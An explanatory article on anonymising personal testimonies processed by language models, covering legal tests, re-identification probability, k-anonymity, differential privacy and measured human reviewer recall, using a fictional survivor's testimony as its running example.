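# Can human review reliably anonymise personal narratives processed by language models?

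## What it means to anonymise a personal narrative

Anonymising a personal narrative means changing a first-person account so that no one can reasonably work out who gave it. These accounts are free text, such as interview transcripts, witness statements and written testimonies. People who have lived through abuse, trafficking or other harm give them to researchers, charities, courts and public inquiries. Those bodies may later publish the accounts, share them or process them with language models, usually after promising anonymity.

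The promise of anonymity often rests on an anonymisation gate, a sequence of checks that a text must pass before anyone releases or reuses it. Software or a language model removes the identifying details, and then a person checks the result for any it missed. Whether the person catches them is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as identifying and who is looking.

### Names, details and turns of phrase

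A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or email address, is enough by itself to name or contact one person. A contextual detail, usually called a "quasi-identifier" in the technical literature, is something many people share, such as an occupation, a town or a date, but it can single someone out when combined with other details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog.

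Personal narratives contain many details that can identify someone in combination. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data*, guidance from the UK's national archive for social research, lists common examples: a rare occupation in a small community, a detailed timeline, a distinctive career, an unusual experience, and a relative or colleague whom readers could identify. The guidance uses the term "jigsaw identification" for identifying someone by piecing such details together.

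The testimony below is fictional, including the speaker and the town. Bold type marks the name, italics mark contextual details, and angled quotation marks enclose turns of phrase.

> My name is **Ilse Varrow**. I was *nineteen* when I came to *Harnsey* to *gut herring at the cannery*. The *foreman kept my passport in a biscuit tin*. He had us, «that's the long and short of it». In *March 2014, the week of the flood*, I walked out in *his wife's boots*, *nine miles to the police station*, and «not a soul stopped, not a one». I *cut hair* now, and *my daughter is ten*. I still can't abide brine, «so I can't».

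Only two words here are a direct identifier. The italic passages vary widely in how much they reveal. Being nineteen does little to narrow down who the person is, but perhaps only one person in the world left a cannery in the foreman's wife's boots. Some details can also be recovered from others. If an editor deletes "March 2014" but leaves the flood, a reader can still find the date, because the local paper will have printed it. The text also includes the daughter, who never gave her consent. The turns of phrase contain no facts, but someone who has heard Ilse talk might recognise them.

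If the charity that recorded Ilse calls her "Anna" and keeps a list matching invented names to real ones, it has pseudonymised her account. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes or invented names, but someone with further information can still identify the person. Anonymisation is meant to prevent that too. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation that keeps the means of identification still holds personal data, however securely it stores the list. The distinction matters because data protection law does not apply to anonymous information.

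### The steps of a gate

The first step is automatic detection. Most systems begin with named entity recognition, software that labels the names, places, organisations and dates in a text. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common first pass in longer pipelines, and as weak on implicit identifiers and context. Some tools are much simpler, such as the UK Data Service's set of Microsoft Word macros, which highlight numbers and capitalised words and leave every decision to the user. In Ilse's account, the macros would highlight her name, the town, the month and the year, but miss the biscuit tin and the boots.

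Next comes masking or rewriting. Entity masking puts a label or a blank where each detected expression stood:

> I was [age] when I came to [place] to gut herring at the cannery. The foreman kept my passport in a biscuit tin.

Rewriting changes the wording itself, usually by making it more general:

> I was in my late teens when I took a job in food processing on the coast. My supervisor held my identity documents.

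The second version protects Ilse better but loses much of what made the story hers. The UK Data Service warns against removing either too much or too little. In its example, replacing every detail with an X leaves a passage that is hardly worth reading, while replacing only the employer's name still reveals the speaker's city, friends and family. Its preferred version replaces identifying details with descriptions, such as "a local company" for the employer and "city in Eastern England" for Norwich.

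Language models can now do the rewriting. In the studies that Deußer and colleagues reviewed, models removed or replaced identifying passages and kept the prose fluent, but were less reliably consistent and complete. Sending a raw testimony to an outside server already discloses it to someone, so the UK Data Service tells data holders to run such tools locally. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) built a locally run anonymiser for interview transcripts, described in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*.

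A person then checks the result. The UK Data Service says that automated anonymisation, whatever the tool, "should always be supplemented with careful review", to catch missed identifiers and prevent needless loss of data. *A practical guide to anonymisation tools* (2026), from the Swiss social science data archive FORS, recommends a pilot on a small sample, a careful review of the results and a log of every decision. The Finnish Social Science Data Archive's *AI for Verifying Text File Anonymisation* describes 2025 tests of the reverse order, in which researchers anonymised transcripts by hand and AI tools then checked them under an expert's supervision.

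All of this advice assumes that a careful reader finds what software misses, but the UK Data Service gives no figure for how much a careful reader finds. Adeseye and colleagues assume the opposite, that manual anonymisation is inconsistent and frequently misses critical identifiers, though they offer this as the reason for building their tool.

The last step is release, which may be within the organisation, to one named recipient or a defined group, or to the public. The ICO asks for the most robust anonymisation for public release, because the publisher can hardly ever take a text back after finding that people in it are identifiable. A holder that controls who reads a text and on what terms can leave more detail in.

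### Who might try to identify the speaker

A stranger can learn about Ilse only from the text and from searches, but these can reveal a lot. The ICO's list of places an intruder might look includes press archives, the electoral roll, genealogy websites, social media and AI chatbots. A stranger reading Ilse's account would probably start by searching for floods in March 2014 and coastal towns with a cannery. This work used to be slow, which gave people some protection. The EDPB now expects AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of searches by themselves, to reduce the time and cost of running identification techniques and gathering scattered public information.

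An acquaintance already knows the speaker or the events. The foreman knows whose passport was in the tin, which week she left and what she had on her feet, so he can identify her without a search engine even if her name is removed from the text. His wife and the other women from the cannery are in much the same position. The ICO includes estranged partners and stalkers in its examples of intruders, and notes that a person may recognise a family member from a mark on a crime map that the public could not link to anyone.

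The EDPB also counts partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours as possible intruders, but adds that they often have limited access to the data. In one of its worked examples, a research institute rules out everyone who knows the patients personally, because the data table stays locked inside the institute and a leak would be very unlikely to reach them. That reasoning is sound for a locked table but not for a published testimony, which the foreman can read like anybody else.

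An institution may be able to identify a narrator from its own records. The police station that Ilse walked to may have logged her name and the date she arrived. A hospital, a benefits office or the charity that recorded the interview may hold something similar, and any of them could identify her by looking up one week's records in one town. The ICO thinks professionals bound by confidentiality are unlikely intruders, unless something such as money gives them a reason to break the rules. The EDPB is more wary, and its list of possible intruders includes rogue employees as well as law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which often have wide legal powers to collect further data.

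### The legal tests

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if no one can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. The chance of identification need not be zero, but on the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) reading of the case law, it must be insignificant in reality, and data holders should be cautious about arguing that nobody would have a motive to identify the person. A recipient's contractual promise not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition.

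In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor divided the question into three risks. Singling out means isolating one person's record, as when only one account in a collection comes from a woman who left a cannery during a flood. Linkability means connecting records about the same person, such as Ilse's testimony and a newspaper report. Inference means deducing something new, for instance that a particular hairdresser once had her passport taken.

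Text may be unable to meet these criteria if they are applied strictly. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare agency (NAV), examines one judgment from a set of 13,759 European Court of Human Rights cases. Masking the names, places, dates and sums made it reasonable to assume that nobody could single out the applicant from the text alone. But anyone with the original judgments could still match the masked text to its source, because the phrase "was advised that an appeal against" occurred in no other case. After NAV masked every phrase that allowed such a match, the only content words left were "applicant", "born", "lives" and "law". NAV concludes that the safest course is to treat de-identified text as personal data permanently, unless the holder deletes the original.

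The Finnish Social Science Data Archive's *Anonymisation of Qualitative Data* rejects the claim that interviews cannot be anonymised, but it too requires researchers to destroy the original files at the end. The two bodies therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both treat the surviving original as the obstacle to anonymisation.

The EDPB's 2026 draft is more flexible. It turns the three risks into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. A detailed life story will nearly always fail No Record Isolation, which forbids any unique combination of attributes, so whether a narrative is anonymous will usually depend on the further analysis. Under the draft, anonymisation can also succeed while the original still exists, because the same text can be anonymous for one party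 and personal data for another. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

That party-by-party approach follows a ruling of September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, which happens to concern free text. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them, under codes, to the auditing firm Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) settled three points:

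- A personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, with no need to examine its content, purpose or effect.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, since the coding may really prevent a recipient from identifying the author.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collecting body can identify at the time of collection, whatever the recipient can do later.

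A charity that holds the key to Ilse's code name would therefore have to tell her where her testimony is going, even if the recipient could never identify her. A recipient also can't always treat data as anonymous just because it can't identify anyone from them. The EDPB holds that data that are personal for one body are also personal for a company that processes them on that body's behalf. This rule would seem to cover a firm that runs a language model over testimonies on the charity's instructions.

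The definition of personal data has been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have narrowed it. Data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. In February the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the latter being the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, keeping the existing definition and adding wording on pseudonymisation. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes amending the definition, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The existing definition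 remains the law. Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and talks between the institutions cannot start until it does.

The UK shares the "reasonably likely" standard and adds the motivated intruder test. The ICO asks data holders to imagine a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet and public records, and is willing to question people who might know more. They must also consider what the intruder already knows. An educated guess does not count as a disclosure, even if it is correct. That rule makes sense for statistics but suits testimony less well, because a violent man may act on a good guess. The guidance has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025.

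The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) sets out two routes for health care bodies covered by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. Under Expert Determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of identification is "very small", a term with no numerical definition, as Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* (2012) points out. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 listed types of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify someone. JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* notes that both routes leave some risk even when applied properly. For narratives, the condition about actual knowledge matters most. According to the account on Mondaq, whether a holder must redact a free-text passage depends on whether the passage gives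 the holder actual knowledge of who the patient is, so a clinic that did not know the biscuit tin could identify the patient could leave it in.

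## What probability predicts about details and missed identifiers

Whether a biscuit tin or a pair of boots identifies someone depends on how many other people the account would fit. Probability theory offers a way to estimate that number and how often a text will still contain an identifier after a careful reader has checked it.

### How details combine

Suppose a country has 5 million adults, and a testimony reveals the speaker's occupation, district, age band and family circumstances, such as raising a child alone. If the details are independent, meaning knowing one does not change the odds of another, an intruder can multiply their frequencies.

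| Detail | Share of adults who have it | Expected number who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1 in 2,000 | 2,500 |
| District | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| Age band | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Family circumstance | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |

The speaker fits the details even when the expected number of people who do is 0.5, so what matters to her is whether anyone else fits too. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives a formula for the chance that nobody else does. If a share p of a population of n people has some combination of details, the chance that a person with that combination is the only one is (1 − p)^(n − 1). Here p is 1 in 10 million, so the chance that the speaker is the only one is about 61%.

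When several people fit, an intruder can still pick the right one by chance. Including such guesses, the chance that a match is correct is [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (np), or about 79% in the example. Without the family circumstance it would be only 20%. Rocher and colleagues devised their method to test an argument data holders sometimes make, that a match proves little because the record could belong to someone else. In this example, it would belong to someone else only about one time in five.

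The size of the starting population matters as much as the details. The foreman in Ilse's story starts from the people at the cannery, not from 5 million adults. If she had 39 workmates there, one detail that 1 person in 50 shares would have a 45% chance of fitting only her, and two independent details of that kind would have a 98% chance. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, model how success falls as the number of candidates grows. By their model, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000 would identify about 21% among 10,000. They warn against being reassured by a low average success rate, because even 5% means that some people are identifiable.

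### When details go together

Real details are rarely independent. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,500 people in the speaker's occupation live in her district, because the canneries are there. The expected number of people who fit all the details rises from 0.5 to 10, so she is much safer than the multiplication suggested. If only five of them live in her district, the expected number falls to 0.05, so she is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knows only how common each detail is on its own cannot tell which situation applies.

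*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives examples from Illinois. One Chicago ZIP code (a US postal code) consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65, so a birth date in 1954 nearly identified someone there. Another ZIP code reportedly had only two black women. Sweeney concludes that a data holder has to check combinations of details against the whole population.

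Using 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and full date of birth were likely to make 87% of the US population unique. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Many people are unique because there are so many possible combinations. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 54,805 voters, but its five ZIP codes, two genders and a century of birth dates make 365,000 combinations. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%, which is much lower but still most of the population.

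Sweeney had also shown that supposedly anonymous health records could be matched to a named person. In *k-Anonymity* (2002), she describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and comparing it with the health records of state employees. Six voters shared the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

In 2019, Rocher and colleagues re-examined this case with a model that accounts for correlations between attributes. They estimated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. The model estimates that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and the paper's abstract extends this figure to Americans in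 general. A testimony of a few pages can easily contain 15 facts about its speaker, but a stranger can use only those that another source also records.

### k-anonymity, and why text resists it

Sweeney's 2002 paper sets out k-anonymity, a standard for releasing tables. The data holder lists the columns that an intruder could match with outside sources, then blurs or deletes values until every combination in those columns appears in at least k rows. In her example k is 2, and the released table gives only the year of birth and the first four digits of the ZIP code. Two black men born in 1965 look the same in it, so an intruder who knows those facts about one of them cannot tell whether he was the patient with chest pain or the one who was short of breath. In health data, k = 5 is a common threshold, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

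The standard hides which row belongs to a person, but it may not hide what the row contains. Two black women in Sweeney's table also look the same, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that one of them is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

The method also assumes, as Sweeney states, that the holder can identify every attribute that might appear in outside sources. That is plausible for a hospital table with columns for birth date, sex and ZIP code, but a testimony has no such columns. Almost any clause in it could match something outside, and nobody can list in advance everything that a neighbour might mention or a newspaper or court file might contain. Many details, such as the boots, also occur only once in a collection, so the holder can reach k = 2 only by cutting them or replacing them with something vaguer, like "borrowed clothes".

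*Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways researchers have adapted the idea to text. One generalises the personal terms in a document until at least a set number of documents could have produced the edited text. Another uses web data to measure how strongly each term is associated with the person, and masks the terms above a threshold. Using these methods still requires deciding which terms count as personal or what an intruder could know.

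People do not fully agree on that decision either. Papadopoulou and colleagues measured agreement on 274 court cases that more than one annotator had marked up. Agreement was 0.46 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on whether a passage was a direct identifier, a contextual detail or safe to leave, and 0.79 when measured character by character. The researchers call this moderate and attribute it to the task, which can have several correct solutions.

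### How small miss rates add up

Even if the holder has decided which details must go, a reader still has to find them all. If a text contains n identifiers and the reader finds each one with probability r, independently of the others, the probability of finding them all is r^n. At r = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 36%, so a reader with 95% recall would leave at least one identifier in nearly two out of three such texts.

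To have a 90% chance of removing every identifier from a text that contains 20, a reader needs a recall of about 99.5%. Cleaning a whole collection is harder, since a reader with 99% recall would miss at least one identifier in about 18 of 100 such testimonies.

A second reader should help a great deal if the two readers' errors are independent. If each reader finds a given identifier with probability r, both miss it with probability (1 − r)^2, so two readers who each find 95% of identifiers should together find 99.75%.

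| Recall of each reader | 20 identifiers, one reader | 20 identifiers, two readers | 50 identifiers, one reader | 50 identifiers, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 8% | 88% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 61% | 99.5% |

*Chance that a text comes out clean, if all errors are independent.*

The two-reader columns are probably too optimistic, because some identifiers are harder to spot than others and tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose every reader finds 18 of the 20 identifiers but has only a 50% chance of finding each of the other two. Average recall is still 95%, but one reader finds all 20 only 25% of the time. Two readers together find them all 56% of the time, instead of the 95% predicted if every identifier were equally easy to spot, and five readers do so 94% of the time. If nobody without local knowledge could recognise the two hard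 details, adding more outside readers would not help.

Ilse's flood is a detail of this kind. Two editors in a distant city may both leave it in, even if they never confer, because neither thinks of it as a date. A second reader who sees the first one's deletions may trust them and read less closely, which makes both even more likely to miss the same details. Software can have the same difficulty. Krčo and colleagues found that the risk remaining after automatic anonymisation rose from 44% to 69% when identifiers appeared in non-standard forms.

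Errors can also cluster in a few texts, and the simple formula r^n then underestimates the share of texts with no missed identifiers for a given average recall. For example, a tired reader may miss five identifiers in one transcript and none in the next four. A second reader is most useful for such lapses of attention, because someone fresh will catch much of what the first reader missed, but helps least when both lack the knowledge to recognise an identifier. A holder can narrow these shared gaps by choosing a second reader who knows different things, such as someone from the speaker's town.

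The formula also gives every miss the same weight. Krčo and colleagues point out that a tool can score high recall by removing low-risk details while leaving the few that matter. A human reader can do the same by deleting "nineteen" and overlooking the surname.

### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy replaces the search for identifiers with controlled randomness. In an old survey method that shows the idea, each person tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing question. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes or no according to the second toss. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no will say yes 25% of the time. The first person is only three times as likely to say yes as the second, so anyone who says yes can plausibly deny that it was true.

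Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, give the general definition. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set of possible outputs R,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. In the coin survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. At ε = 10, one input can be about 22,000 times as likely as another to produce what the intruder sees.

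What the guarantee protects depends on how "neighbouring" is defined. In the original version, neighbouring databases differ by one person's record, so a published statistic comes out much the same whether or not Ilse took part. When her testimony is published by itself, any two testimonies count as neighbours, and the output must be almost as likely to have come from somebody else's story as from hers. Mattern and colleagues doubt that text meeting such a strong condition would still be useful.

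Many methods therefore protect single words. The software turns each word into a list of numbers that places words of similar meaning close together, adds random noise to the numbers, and replaces the word with one near the new position, so "herring" might become "mackerel". These methods usually relax the definition so that protection is strongest between words with similar meanings. An intruder may be unable to tell "herring" from "mackerel", but could more easily tell "herring" from "passport".

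However, budgets add up across a text. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* that with a budget of 3 for each word, a document of n words has a budget of 3n. For a testimony of 100 words that is 300, and e^300 has 131 digits, so the bound no longer rules anything out in practice. Mattern and colleagues add that the relaxed definition can hide this growth, because the measure of distance between texts grows with their length and makes ε look small. In *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026) instead fixed the budget for whole documents, at values from 5.2 to 935. Even with the same total, privacy and usefulness differed significantly depending on how they divided the text and distributed the budget, so a charity cannot judge from ε alone how well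 a testimony is protected.

Protecting whole sentences runs into a similar problem. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) covers a form of differential privacy, common in model training, that allows a small probability of failure. Extending the guarantee from one sentence to k sentences multiplies that probability by k × e^((k − 1)ε). For 20 sentences at ε = 1, the factor is about 3.6 billion, so even a tiny allowance for failure can exceed 1, which leaves no guarantee.

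Word-by-word noise also preserves the surrounding context, because the output has as many words as the original, in the same order. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues found that language models can infer some of the original meaning from what remains. They also found that the data holder can use this ability to make the noisy text more coherent, and in some settings better protected, by running a model over it before release.

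The loss of meaning is considerable. When Mattern and colleagues tested one word-level method at ε = 8, it changed the word type 17.3% of the time, for instance from a noun to an adjective, so about every sixth word probably introduced a grammatical error. Even at that setting, the method gave little protection in their tests. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that differential privacy reduced the risk of re-identification somewhat and the usefulness of the text significantly. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) found that methods without differential privacy preserve meaning better but could not match its measured protection.

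*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds randomness to individual characters in emails and clinical notes before they go to a language model. Models reconstructed sensitive personal information about as rarely as random words, and recovered non-sensitive words much more often. That is promising for names and numbers, but it seems less helpful for Ilse, because "biscuit tin" and "his wife's boots" are made up of ordinary words that a model may well restore.

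Papadopoulou and colleagues think differential privacy is better suited to generating synthetic text than to redaction, because at reasonable privacy budgets it generally transforms a text completely. An archive could use it to produce invented testimonies for training a model, but not to publish what Ilse said.

### Why a safe release can become unsafe

An intruder can combine a release with anything that becomes available later. Sweeney's 2002 paper demonstrates this with two tables made from the same patient records, each of which meets k-anonymity at k = 2. One gives a white man's birth year as 1964 but hides the last digit of his ZIP code, and he shares those details with two other men. The other gives his full ZIP code but only the decade of his birth, and again he matches two other men. Both tables list his medical complaint, shortness of breath. An intruder who uses it to join them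 gets a white man born in 1964 with ZIP code 02138, and only one patient fits that description.

Her remedy is to base each new release on the previous one, or to treat everything already released as something an intruder could match. An archive can do that with its own tables, but it can't control what a court, a newspaper or the speaker's relatives publish afterwards.

In the example of the 5 million adults, suppose that no public source shows anyone's family circumstances when the testimony is released. A stranger can use only the occupation, district and age band, which fit an expected five people. Some years later, a genealogy website publishes those family details, and the expected number falls to 0.5. The chance that a match is correct rises from 20% to 79%, even though the testimony is unchanged.

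Differential privacy gives more lasting protection than manual redaction, because its bound does not depend on what the intruder already knows or learns later. But each further release from the same account uses up more of the privacy budget, and the bound guarantees little if that budget was already in the hundreds. When people redact text by hand, a check on the day of release covers only the sources that exist then.

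## How much human reviewers miss

A reviewer needs recall of about 99.5% to have a good chance of finding every identifier in a text that contains 20. Researchers have measured how close people come to this, mostly using hospital notes, because developers need notes marked up by hand to test their software.

### Names, dates and places in clinical notes

In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) had three clinicians from local hospitals search 2,434 nursing notes on 163 intensive care patients. Each worked alone, marking names, dates, places, phone numbers and ages over 89. An early version of the team's software then searched for anything the clinicians had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. The final list had 1,779 identifiers, and the team calculated each clinician's recall, the share of that list the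 clinician had found.

| Readers | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three | 98% | 98% | 99% |

*Recall of clinicians in the study by Neamatullah and colleagues. Two or three readers get credit for an identifier if any one of them marked it.*

On average, a single clinician missed nearly one identifier in five, and the least thorough missed more than one in three. At 81% recall, a single reader would find every identifier in a text containing 20 only about 1.5% of the time. If three readers checked the text and an editor removed everything that any of them marked, rather than only what all three marked, no identifiers would remain about two-thirds of the time.

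Extra readers helped less than they would have if their errors were independent. Two independent readers with 81% recall would miss about 4% of the identifiers, and three would miss 0.7%. The actual pairs missed 6% and the trios 2%, so some identifiers were probably hard for everyone. The true recall may also be lower than the table shows, because the list included only identifiers that a reader or the software had noticed.

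Nursing notes differ from testimony in ways that could raise or lower these figures. They are full of abbreviations, misspellings and stray capitals, which make names harder to spot. The identifiers were also sparse, about one in every 190 words, so a reviewer could read several notes that contained none. A third of the identifiers were clinicians' names and only 54 were patients' names. Reviewers might notice the name of the person the text is about more reliably than other names, but an overall average can't show whether they do.

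Speed may explain some of the misses. In earlier work, the same group found that junior doctors got through about 18,000 words an hour. That is 300 words a minute, which is fast even for ordinary reading.

A clinician working alone missed considerably more identifiers than software developed by Neamatullah and colleagues. The software found 96.7% of the identifiers in the notes the team had used to develop it and an estimated 94.3% in new notes, but the team still thought it was probably not accurate enough for releasing medical records to the public.

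Reviewers missed much less in a more recent study, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025). Two clinicians marked the identifying words in each of 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford's hospitals. Measured against the most senior clinician's marks, a single colleague found 98.6% of those words, and the best software, a Microsoft service, found 95%. Whenever two clinicians differed, one had overlooked a word, and they always agreed once someone pointed it out.

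The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Kuo and colleagues scored the software against a list that both clinicians had agreed on, but scored the human reader against one colleague, who also made mistakes. The senior clinician's list lacked about 3.3% of the words that the other reader marked. Since every difference was an oversight, the senior clinician must have missed those words, and so found only about 97% of the combined list.

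That is still far better than 81%, and the material probably explains much of the gap. The pathology reports followed a template, so identifiers tended to appear in the same places. The readers also had every reason to be careful, because they were members of the research team. Even so, a reader with 98.6% recall would find all 20 identifiers in a text only about three times in four. The study also can't show how well readers find the names that matter most, because only 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients or their relatives.

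Software can sometimes find identifying details that careful readers have missed. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) used 3,000 emergency department notes from Bordeaux. Two experts had marked up the notes independently, and a third had settled the differences. The experts found nothing identifying in 2,066 of the notes. Language models that the team had trained for the task flagged identifying details in 65 of these, or about 3%.

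Most of the flags were false alarms. The experts had missed an identifier in nine notes (five places, three names and one date), and the models were wrong about 53 others. The published counts don't account for the other three notes. The experts' confirmed error rate is 9 in 2,066, or about 0.4%. They had found 1,919 of the 1,928 identifiers now known, a recall of 99.5%.

A 20-identifier text requires this level of accuracy, but reaching it took two experts and an adjudicator, on notes that averaged only 439 characters. The figure may also overstate the experts' accuracy. The models were trained on notes that experts had marked up in the same way, so they may miss the same things, and Dorémus and colleagues accept that some errors may remain that no model detected. The experts had also found nothing in any of the nine notes, so the figure leaves out anything they overlooked in notes where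 they had found something else.

People agree less when a text has more to remove. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) describes two collections of American patient records in which annotators marked a longer list of identifiers, including professions and hospital names. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 for general records and 0.85 for psychiatric intake notes, which contain more identifiers per page. The intake notes are probably the closest of all these clinical texts to a testimony. However, both scores reflect oversights as well as differences of opinion about what counts as an identifier, and opinion accounts for much more of the disagreement when the reader has to judge contextual details.

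### Judging contextual details in court cases

Pilán and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the lives of the people who brought the cases and mention many others. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo annotated the judgments. For each case, a student received the name of one person to protect and the opening sections of the judgment, in which software had already highlighted likely names, dates and places. The student first corrected the highlighting. Students had added or edited about 24% of the items on the final lists. The student then classed each item as a direct identifier, a contextual detail to mask, or something that could stay.

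The students assessed a contextual detail by asking whether an outsider might already know it or could find it out, and whether the details together would point to one person. Lasting attributes such as a birth date or ethnicity normally counted as potentially identifying. Whether an event counted depended on who was likely to hear about it. Other people might well know when someone went into hospital, for example, but not exactly when he went to the grocery store. The students treated anything on the web as public, except the original judgment. Under the guidelines, they could usually rely on intuition and did not need to search.

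This rule is designed to stop strangers from identifying the narrator. A student applying it to Ilse's account would probably leave the biscuit tin in, although the foreman would recognise it.

The students often disagreed. They marked exactly the same passage and put it in the same class for 67% of items, which corresponds to the moderate 0.46 reported earlier after correcting for chance. By the same strict count, they agreed on only 75% of items about something as simple as whether a passage was a place, a date or an organisation, so part of the disagreement was about where a passage begins and ends.

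Of the 4,299 distinct disagreements in which two students marked the same passage but classed it differently, 4,062 were over whether a contextual detail needed masking. The other 237 were over whether something was a direct identifier or a contextual detail, so both students would have masked it. In no case did one student call something a direct identifier while another chose to leave it in. The count excludes passages that one student failed to mark at all, but it suggests that trained readers rarely disagree about whether to mask names and numbers that directly identify a person.

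Organisations and dates caused about half of the disagreements over masking. Regional courts were especially difficult, because the name of a court can be a clue to where the applicant lives. The students also had different thresholds for masking. On average they masked 68% of the items they marked, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between students, although the guidelines said to expect that most items could stay unmasked.

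Annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In an invented example, Pilán and colleagues describe a British researcher who brings a case against Sweden. Both annotators mask his name, the case number and the date. One also masks "British", while the other masks "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher". Either version may be safe, because the combination of these details identifies the man, and there is more than one way to break it up. The benchmark therefore keeps each annotator's choices separate instead of merging them into one correct answer.

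The example also shows that masking only what both annotators chose can be riskier than using either annotator's version, because the text would still reveal that a British researcher took Sweden to court. The same could happen to Ilse if one editor removed the flood and kept the cannery, another did the reverse, and a third restored both details because the first two had not agreed on them.

There is, then, no fixed list of contextual details to measure recall against, and a reader who leaves in something that a colleague would cut has not necessarily missed anything. The useful test is whether the finished text still points to one person. The students came closest to applying that test in a final review, when they swapped work in pairs. Each read the partner's text with the masked items replaced by asterisks and judged whether it protected the person well enough. When in doubt, the reviewer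 searched the web to try to identify the person.

The students reviewed 956 of the 2,208 sets of annotations in this way. Pilán and colleagues do not report how many decisions the reviews changed or whether anyone identified an applicant, so it is unclear how much the reviews improved the annotations. Marking and checking one case took 22 minutes on average, for a text of about 1,400 words and punctuation marks. At that rate, an interview ten times as long would take nearly four hours.

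### What people think a text reveals

A text can also reveal facts it never states. In one short comment in *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), the writer says that after he turned 30, people respected him more for driving them around. A language model can infer from this that he is a taxi driver, which gives an intruder one more contextual detail.

Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary people notice such clues. They showed 240 adults in the United States four short synthetic comments each, and knew what a model could infer from them. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes: age, sex, birthplace, location, education, income, occupation or relationship status. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight.

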